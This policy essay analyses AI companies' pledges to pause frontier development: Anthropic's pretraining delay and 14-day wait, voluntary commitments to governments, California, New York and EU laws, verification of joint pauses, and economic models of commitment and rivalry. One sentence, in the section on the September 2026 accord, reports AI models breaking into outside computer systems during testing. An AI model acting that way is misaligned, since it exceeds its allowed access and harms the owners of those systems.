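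Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. It did not withdraw the models already on sale.

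Some of these steps were already happening when Amodei announced them, while others depend on what Anthropic does later.

| Step | Under way by early December 2026? | What Anthropic still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access for independent evaluators | Yes | Continue it even if their findings are unwelcome |
| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Yes | Extend it if safety and security are not good enough in January |
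| Halt to general release of new frontier models | Yes | Keep it until the safety measures have caught up |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities | No, it applies to future models | Wait each time it finishes such a model |

A company that has already delayed its work has shown that it was willing to give its rivals a chance to gain ground. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company's willingness to wait six weeks is only weak evidence that it would wait for years, as Karnofsky feared the old pledge might require.

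Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. It had not publicly committed to starting in November, so they have only its word that it would otherwise have started then. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and moved to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The transfer of more than 100 staff makes a purely cosmetic delay less likely, and the new evaluators may be able to check.

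The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median effect of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low partly because Anthropic is still doing research with its existing models and can apply any better methods it finds when pretraining begins. The delay may still be worthwhile, depending on how well the company uses the six weeks to make its next model safer.

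Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic applied it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group's model suggests that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate does not independently support Lifland's, since both rely on the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

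Unlike the pretraining delay, the 14-day wait is a promise about the future, and Amodei described it as an experiment. If models keep improving at research, the wait will become more useful, but Anthropic will also lose more each day it goes without its newest model, so the promise will become harder to keep.

Critics thought the steps far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would gain only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) to Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. He considers those practices "woefully inadequate" and argues that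 Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He wants the law to make every company wait longer, 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

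## 2023 to 2026: AI commitments involving governments

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. AI companies have also made promises to governments since 2023, but little except publicity has held them to those promises. Laws in California and the European Union now impose fines for breaking some commitments. Anthropic has also proposed a joint pause, in which each developer would stop only if it could see that its rivals had stopped too.

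### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. They said they would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. Nine more companies joined later. The promises applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and would last until laws covered the same issues. The companies did not specify when they would have to hold back a model.

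In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and searched the companies' publications for answers. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

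The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, where the average was 92 per cent, but half of them made no models that generate either and mostly got full marks for a promise that did not apply to them.

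A company could score zero on a promise it had kept, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, which companies had mostly not promised to provide. A company may also have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. A high score may reflect something a company would have done without the promise. Every company described what its models could do, for example, which it would want to advertise anyway. The government had set up no way to monitor the promises, so two years later outsiders still could not verify compliance with many of them.

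At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise much closer to a pledge to pause. Each agreed to set thresholds at which its models' risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Companies were still signing the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before that summit, and the number of signatories reached 20.

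Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The deadline probably still had some effect, because more than half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) were published in 2025. Some companies may also have been preparing for new laws.

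A company that published a framework set its own thresholds, so it could avoid a pause by raising them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it was often unclear whether companies were following their frameworks. The paper also says that Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

The next large agreement followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems during testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have an internal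 team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have independent board members oversee the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 promises, although each company appoints its own. But the four layers do not specify a level of risk at which a company must stop. The companies had already adopted several of these practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), so signing required little change.

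A separate executive order of 2 June 2026 had led to a voluntary system for the federal government to review advanced models, under rules it kept confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the rules. Secrecy may protect sensitive details, but it prevents outsiders from knowing what a company has agreed to do.

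France led the latest of these agreements, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

| Promise | What triggers action | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
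|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | A new model more powerful than existing ones | None | Nobody | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Risks that reach the company's own thresholds | February 2025, for publishing a framework | Nobody with power to enforce it | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing specific, as the controls apply all the time | None reported | An auditor the company appoints, and its board | None |
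| Paris Call, November 2026 | A serious incident, which signatories should report to one another | None | Outside testers "where appropriate" | None reported |

### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes a company's published safety policy legally binding. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, since they may be the first to know that a company has ignored its framework.

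Under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking its current promises but lets it drop them for the future. It also gives companies a reason to promise less in the enforceable framework. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

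Vague wording makes such a law harder to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work by itself for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

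The fine is also small for the largest companies. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, more than a million times the maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity, or a court's finding that it misled the public, would probably worry OpenAI more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, and the final version dropped that ban.

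The EU's AI Act gives a company less freedom to weaken its own obligations. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own policies say. Most leading Western developers signed a code of practice to show that they comply, though Meta refused. Signatories must write a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office and follow it. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

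This is close to a pledge to pause that is backed by law. The company judges its own model first, but the European Commission can challenge that judgement and demand that the company restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or €600 million for a company with revenue of €20 billion. A company can revise its framework if it explains the change to the AI Office, but it still has a legal duty to reduce the risk.

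### Delays and attempts to override the laws

Governments have found it hard to keep to their own plans for AI. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member governments agreed to postpone them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay did not cover the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

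The Commission had a reasonable case for delay, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. But companies that had prepared on time had paid for work that others could now postpone. Next time, more companies may wait to see whether the deadline moves, which would strengthen the case for moving it.

In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The voluntary promises of 2023 formally remained in place because nobody cancelled them.

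Republicans in Congress then tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Common Dreams reports that a Republican congressman introduced a bill for a temporary ban two months later. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a company that expects courts or Congress to override the law has less reason to spend money complying with it.

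Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could mostly exceed. He also says, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it complied with AI regulations. The five parts of his proposed law are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the development of the most advanced models. The speed limit would be a stronger commitment than anything in SB 53, because a company could not remove it by rewriting its own policy.

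Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain warning traits. Congress has not passed either proposal.

### A pause that depends on rivals

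According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, a joint pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. If a means of verification existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" alongside its rivals. The company stated this as an expectation, not a promise, and it cannot be tested until someone builds a verification system.

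An invented example shows why checking matters. Two developers agree to pause for 12 months. Each values a month of joint pausing at 3 and a month in which both race at 1. A developer that works secretly while the other pauses gets 4 a month until its rival finds out, after which both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 36 over the year. If the rival finds out after 4 months, cheating is worth 24, or 35 if the secret work also leaves a lasting lead that the cheater values at 11.

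Without a lasting lead, then, cheating benefits the cheat only if it stays secret for more than eight months. If each secret month also added a lead worth 3, the cheat would benefit after four months. In its essay, Anthropic warns that a developer that continues while others pause could gain such a lead.

Some critics distrust a proposal to slow down when it comes from the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A joint pause would tend to preserve the leader's position. But the leader also has the most to lose if a rival cheats, so its interest in strong checks may be genuine.

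In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme for GovAI under which AI developers would pause work together. As Felstead (2026) describes it in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

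In the loosest version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In stricter versions, the companies sign an agreement with one another, or each signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

The stricter commitments may be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and courts usually condemn such agreements without considering any justification. Safety may not be an excuse, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause believable, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement that a court could punish.

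A law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove this problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei likewise says that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

### How others could check a pause

Evaluators working inside a company, like those now at Anthropic, could see whether it had stopped a training run. Amodei calls their access the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. Such evaluators would be less useful against a government that hid a project from them.

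To check each other's AI commitments, governments could start with computer chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so governments could record where the chips go and inspect the data centres that hold them. A country can search satellite images for large data centres by itself, but inspections need the other side's cooperation (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

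Finding the chips does not reveal what they are used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record the state of the model they are training. The developer would give a log of the whole training run to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of the training to check whether the results matched the chips' records.

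A pause in research would be harder to check. Researchers can test new methods on far fewer chips than a full training run needs, and can keep working with existing models, as Anthropic's researchers did during the company's own delay. An agreement that covered only large training runs would be easier to verify but would slow progress less.

### The United States and China

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded from Anthropic's conditions that a joint pause would need both countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

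Amodei also attaches conditions. He wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on exports of advanced technology, and he says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Export limits would give American companies more room to slow down without losing their lead, but they also make a joint pause less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to stop while behind.

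During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

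Neither meeting produced a public commitment to pause or a threshold that would trigger a pause. The hotline could help each government learn about a dangerous incident in the other country, but only if the other government reports it.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The two governments could start this work before either is willing to pause. One reason to start early, according to Anthropic's essay, is that the inspection systems behind past arms treaties took decades to build.

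## How the economic lessons apply to a pledge to pause AI

A developer might abandon a pledge to pause for any of three reasons. The promise might already have brought its benefits, so that keeping it now would only hurt the developer. Rivals might carry on while the developer stopped, which would put it at a disadvantage whatever anyone had promised. Or the developer might have learned something that makes the promise look mistaken. This division is an inference from the economic theory, and neither Anthropic nor its critics sort the reasons this way. It matters because binding the developer more tightly solves the first problem but can make the other two worse.

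### Time inconsistency, rivalry and new information

A company can benefit from a pledge to pause AI long before it pauses. People who believe the pledge may join the company, invest in it or stop asking for stricter laws. The company keeps those benefits whether or not it later pauses, just as a government keeps its new medicines after cancelling the patents. This is time inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's sense. The answer is for the company to bind itself so that it cannot back out, which makes it reasonable for people to rely on the pledge.

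The flood plain example only partly fits a pledge to pause AI, however. Refusing to build levees does good only because families expect the refusal, whereas a pause reduces danger even if nobody expected it. A developer that bore the whole risk of a catastrophe and had no rivals might therefore still want to pause when the time came.

Real developers have rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies that each gain by arriving first but count only their own share of the harm their speed might cause. When they race, they go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common speed rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower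 pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because they start from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed.

Rivalry is a different problem from time inconsistency, because stopping alone would already have hurt the company on the day it made its promise. Binding itself to that promise may make the rivalry problem worse, because the careful company then has to stop while less careful ones go on.

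In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing firms that can each stop for good. If the danger is small compared with the profits, each firm carries on whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each wants to stop provided the other does too. When both can also see each other's decisions immediately, a firm can safely stop first because its rival will follow. But if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both race until disaster occurs.

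Fudenberg and Koh begin with a public exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but each is tempted to press on. He thinks some other companies do not want restraint at all.

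New information can also show that a pledge is impossible to keep. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a regulator who makes two promises. One caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, and the other limits the delay to a year so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Keeping both requires safety research to make the most capable model about 57 times less dangerous within 30 months. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17 months even if researchers use all the developer's computing power. If safety research turned out to be half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. Nobody yet knows how productive safety research is, so a regulator who made both promises irrevocable today might be unable to keep both.

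Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, looked for a rule that a regulator would still want to follow after learning more. Three problems can undermine a policy: the firm may change its behaviour to influence later rules, the regulator may rule out a danger that had justified the policy, or the regulator may lose its reason to enforce the policy as the technology advances. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the policies that give the best protection in the worst case, only an adaptive speed limit avoids all three. Under this limit, the regulator caps how far the firm may go in each period, using the evidence available by then. The proof assumes perfect enforcement and a single firm, so the result addresses the problem of new information but not rivalry.

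### Two readings of Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Critics of Anthropic's decision in February 2026 describe something close to time inconsistency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an exchange between Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the company and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the pledge had also helped attract investors.

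Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He also said that many employees, himself included, had shown "pretty poor judgement" by making the commitments sound firmer than they were. But he rejected the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such promises worked so that governments could write them into law. He would not discuss fundraising.

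In Karnofsky's account, the rule was badly designed. He had expected tests of AI models to give clearer evidence of danger than they did. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known that people would regard it as almost unchangeable. His colleague Sam Bowman said that Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. Karnofsky, however, says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and did not prompt the change.

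Rivalry seems the best explanation of why Anthropic would not pause. METR had already allowed for rivalry in its 2023 essay, so it was not new information. Anthropic did learn about unclear test results and unattainable security standards, which is a good reason to redesign the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the idea of pausing. The critics are right that the company had already benefited from people believing its pledge. Breaking the pledge after that does not require bad faith, because even the benevolent government in Kydland and Prescott's proof breaks its word.

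Karnofsky also asks people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He wants revisions to be somewhat difficult, so that companies can't easily change good policies for bad reasons. But a government with discretion also judges each decision only on its merits, and by that standard cancelling the patent on an existing medicine looks good. Mowshowitz points out that public anger over broken commitments was what enforced them. Habryka's position fits the theory of reputation better. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still lose trust for having promised it.

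### When reputation has too little time to work

Lost trust deters a developer only if it expects to need that trust for long enough. In an invented example, pausing would cost a developer 60. Breaking its pledge would cost it 10 in trust every quarter, starting next quarter, as staff leave and regulators become more suspicious. The developer's discount factor is 0.9 per quarter. Over an unlimited future, the lost trust is therefore worth

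10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90

This is more than 60, so the developer keeps its pledge. The table shows how the answer changes if the trust matters for less time.

| How long trust matters | Value today of the trust lost | Does the developer pause? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters | 31 | No |
| 6 quarters | 42 | No |
| 11 quarters | 62 | Yes |
| No limit | 90 | Yes |
| No fixed limit, but a 5% chance each quarter that it stops mattering | 59 | No |

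A developer might expect to build, within a year, a system so powerful that the developer would no longer need the goodwill of employees, customers or governments. It would be like a policymaker in the last year of a term, whose reputation is about to lose its value. The full-speed race in Gan's model lasts six quarters, which is also too short for concern about reputation to sustain the pledge. Even a small chance of such an advance each quarter is enough to make breaking the pledge worthwhile. Outsiders who understand this will doubt the pledge well before the developer breaks it.

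A developer would probably also lose more by pausing just before a decisive advance than by pausing several years earlier. A pledge that relies on reputation is therefore likely to be weakest when models are most dangerous. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not evidence of what any company plans.

The example leaves out the developer's own interest in avoiding a catastrophe. If the developer valued avoiding that risk at 35, the net cost of pausing would be 25, and even four quarters of lost trust would deter it from breaking its pledge. The advance may also not be decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competing countries, finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause rational in more cases, while confidence that it is possible encourages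 racing.

### Who could undo each remedy

If a pledge rests on reputation, the developer can undo it alone by accepting a loss of trust. A developer's reputation among rivals may restrain it more than its reputation with the public. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is high enough, the firms can restrain themselves without any government, and the prospect of a future race can help deter each from breaking that restraint. Restraint is easier to sustain when the firms are more patient and safety research is faster. It is harder when a firm can hide its newest models for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In this model, though, neither firm can win the race outright. If one advance could decide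 it, the threat of racing later would be a weaker deterrent.

Delegating the decision to outside evaluators helps only if the developer cannot easily replace or overrule them. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic can observe the company but cannot order it to stop. Independent evaluators are also hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have social ties to people in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to review the company. He also worries that a reviewer might use secret information to criticise the company unfairly in public, and that the company could not easily rebut the criticism.

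Better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, when trust between the firms is moderate, somewhat faster detection can remove the outcome in which both stop at once, because each firm does better by waiting until it sees the other stop. Much faster detection restores that outcome.

A regulator would be harder for a developer to remove, but the government could overrule it. McCallum's objection to contracts for central bankers applies here, because delegation may only move the temptation from the developer to the government. A government afraid of losing a race to another country would be tempted to allow development for much the same reason that the developer was tempted to continue it.

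A statute can bind every developer in a country, so it addresses rivalry among them as well as broken promises. Developers might welcome one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies that contribute in turn to the same AI product. It shows that suitable regulation can leave both better off by holding them to a level of safety that neither would otherwise choose, and that the companies would even pay for such regulation. But it also finds that weak regulation can backfire.

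The content of the statute matters as much as its existence. In Gan's model of three developers, requiring each to raise the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent, because they still race. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, since it has audits but no speed limit.

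A legislature can repeal its own statutes, and Congress can override a state's law. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites President Trump's cancellation of President Biden's order to show that a change of government can remove safety rules. Dropping a voluntary pledge may make a statute less likely. Karnofsky has found that lawmakers are more willing to require what companies already do, and Mowshowitz replies that this is a reason for companies to keep making commitments.

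No national statute binds a foreign rival, and either government could leave a treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two countries could sustain a joint pause if each might secretly break it. In its example, the trailing country would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years catching up would take less than six months. The leader then has less time to respond to cheating, and both must spend more on monitoring to deter it. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. On these assumptions, the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would need much cheaper monitoring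 or other improvements.

A financial penalty can help hold a developer to its pledge when its reputation is about to lose its value. In the invented example, the developer would lose 60 by pausing and 31 in trust over four quarters by breaking the pledge, so a penalty of 30 would be enough to make breaking it the worse choice. The developer would have to deposit the money beforehand, because a fine imposed after a decisive advance or a catastrophe may deter nobody. Officials who impose a penalty can also waive it, as EU ministers did when they set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. An independent holder of the deposit would be harder to influence than a minister who wanted the developer to win.

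An escape clause could let a developer resume work if its rivals refused to stop, which would reduce the harm of binding itself when it has rivals. The exception in version 2 of Anthropic's policy met few of the conditions for a workable escape clause. Its trigger was a rival's weaker safeguards, but Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. Anthropic also judged for itself whether the exception applied, and the policy did not say when the old safeguards would return.

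The exception also covered a rival that was only about to pass a threshold, which adds a danger like the one Obstfeld found in currency pegs. If two developers have such clauses and each expects the other to go ahead, both can invoke them and go ahead, making both forecasts come true. Requiring an independent body to confirm the trigger would reduce this risk, and then only that body, or whoever controlled it, could release a developer from its pledge. METR's 2023 essay suggested, as a further safeguard, that a company using the exception should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, which few companies would say lightly.

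### Capability tests and creative accounting

A government near its deficit limit can cut spending or reclassify it, just as a developer near a capability threshold can improve its safeguards or conclude that its model falls short of the threshold. In both cases, a harsher consequence for crossing the limit gives people more reason to adjust the measurement. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic.

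Creative accounting is easier to detect than a wrong judgement that a model is harmless. A government that keeps borrowing out of its reported deficit usually still has to report the debt, so von Hagen and Wolff could compare the two figures. There is no second figure for checking a judgement about a model. Other researchers can repeat some of the tests, but they may see the model only after its release, and the results of tests that share a flaw will agree even if they are wrong.

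Anthropic reduced the pressure by removing the automatic pause. Karnofsky expects the company's new Risk Reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a pause. But the change also weakens the warning that a threshold provides. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that prompts anyone to react. Governments have handled a similar problem by letting fiscal councils make forecasts while ministers keep control of budgets. Similarly, a developer could keep an automatic pause but have an outside body judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

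### Where the comparison with inflation is weak

Statistical offices publish inflation every month, so people can regularly check whether a central bank is doing its job. A developer may need to make a long pause only once. Until then, outsiders cannot tell a company that would keep its pledge from one that would not, because both behave the same way. The evidence on whether to pause is also harder to interpret than a 9 per cent rise in prices. Even a large trial did not settle how much Anthropic's models would help with a biological attack.

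Mistakes in monetary policy are painful but usually reversible. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates too late in 2022, but inflation still came down. A company that fails to pause AI development before a catastrophe may have no chance to correct the error. The effects of an unnecessary pause could also be hard to reverse if a less careful rival took the lead. Economists can compare decades of inflation under different central banks, but nobody has comparable evidence on pauses in AI development.

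A central bank has no rival issuing the same currency, and in the basic models it shares the public's goals. An AI company has competitors, and shareholders whose interests can differ from the public's. The case for central bank independence therefore supports taking the decision to pause away from the developer more clearly than it supports trusting the developer to bind itself.

Some of what economists learned about promises that rarely come due may still apply to a pause. Eggertsson and Woodford wanted central banks to follow their crisis rule in ordinary years too, so that people could watch them keep it. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These waits could serve a similar purpose if evaluators inside the company report whether each one happens, although keeping short waits is weak evidence that the company would keep a long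 one.
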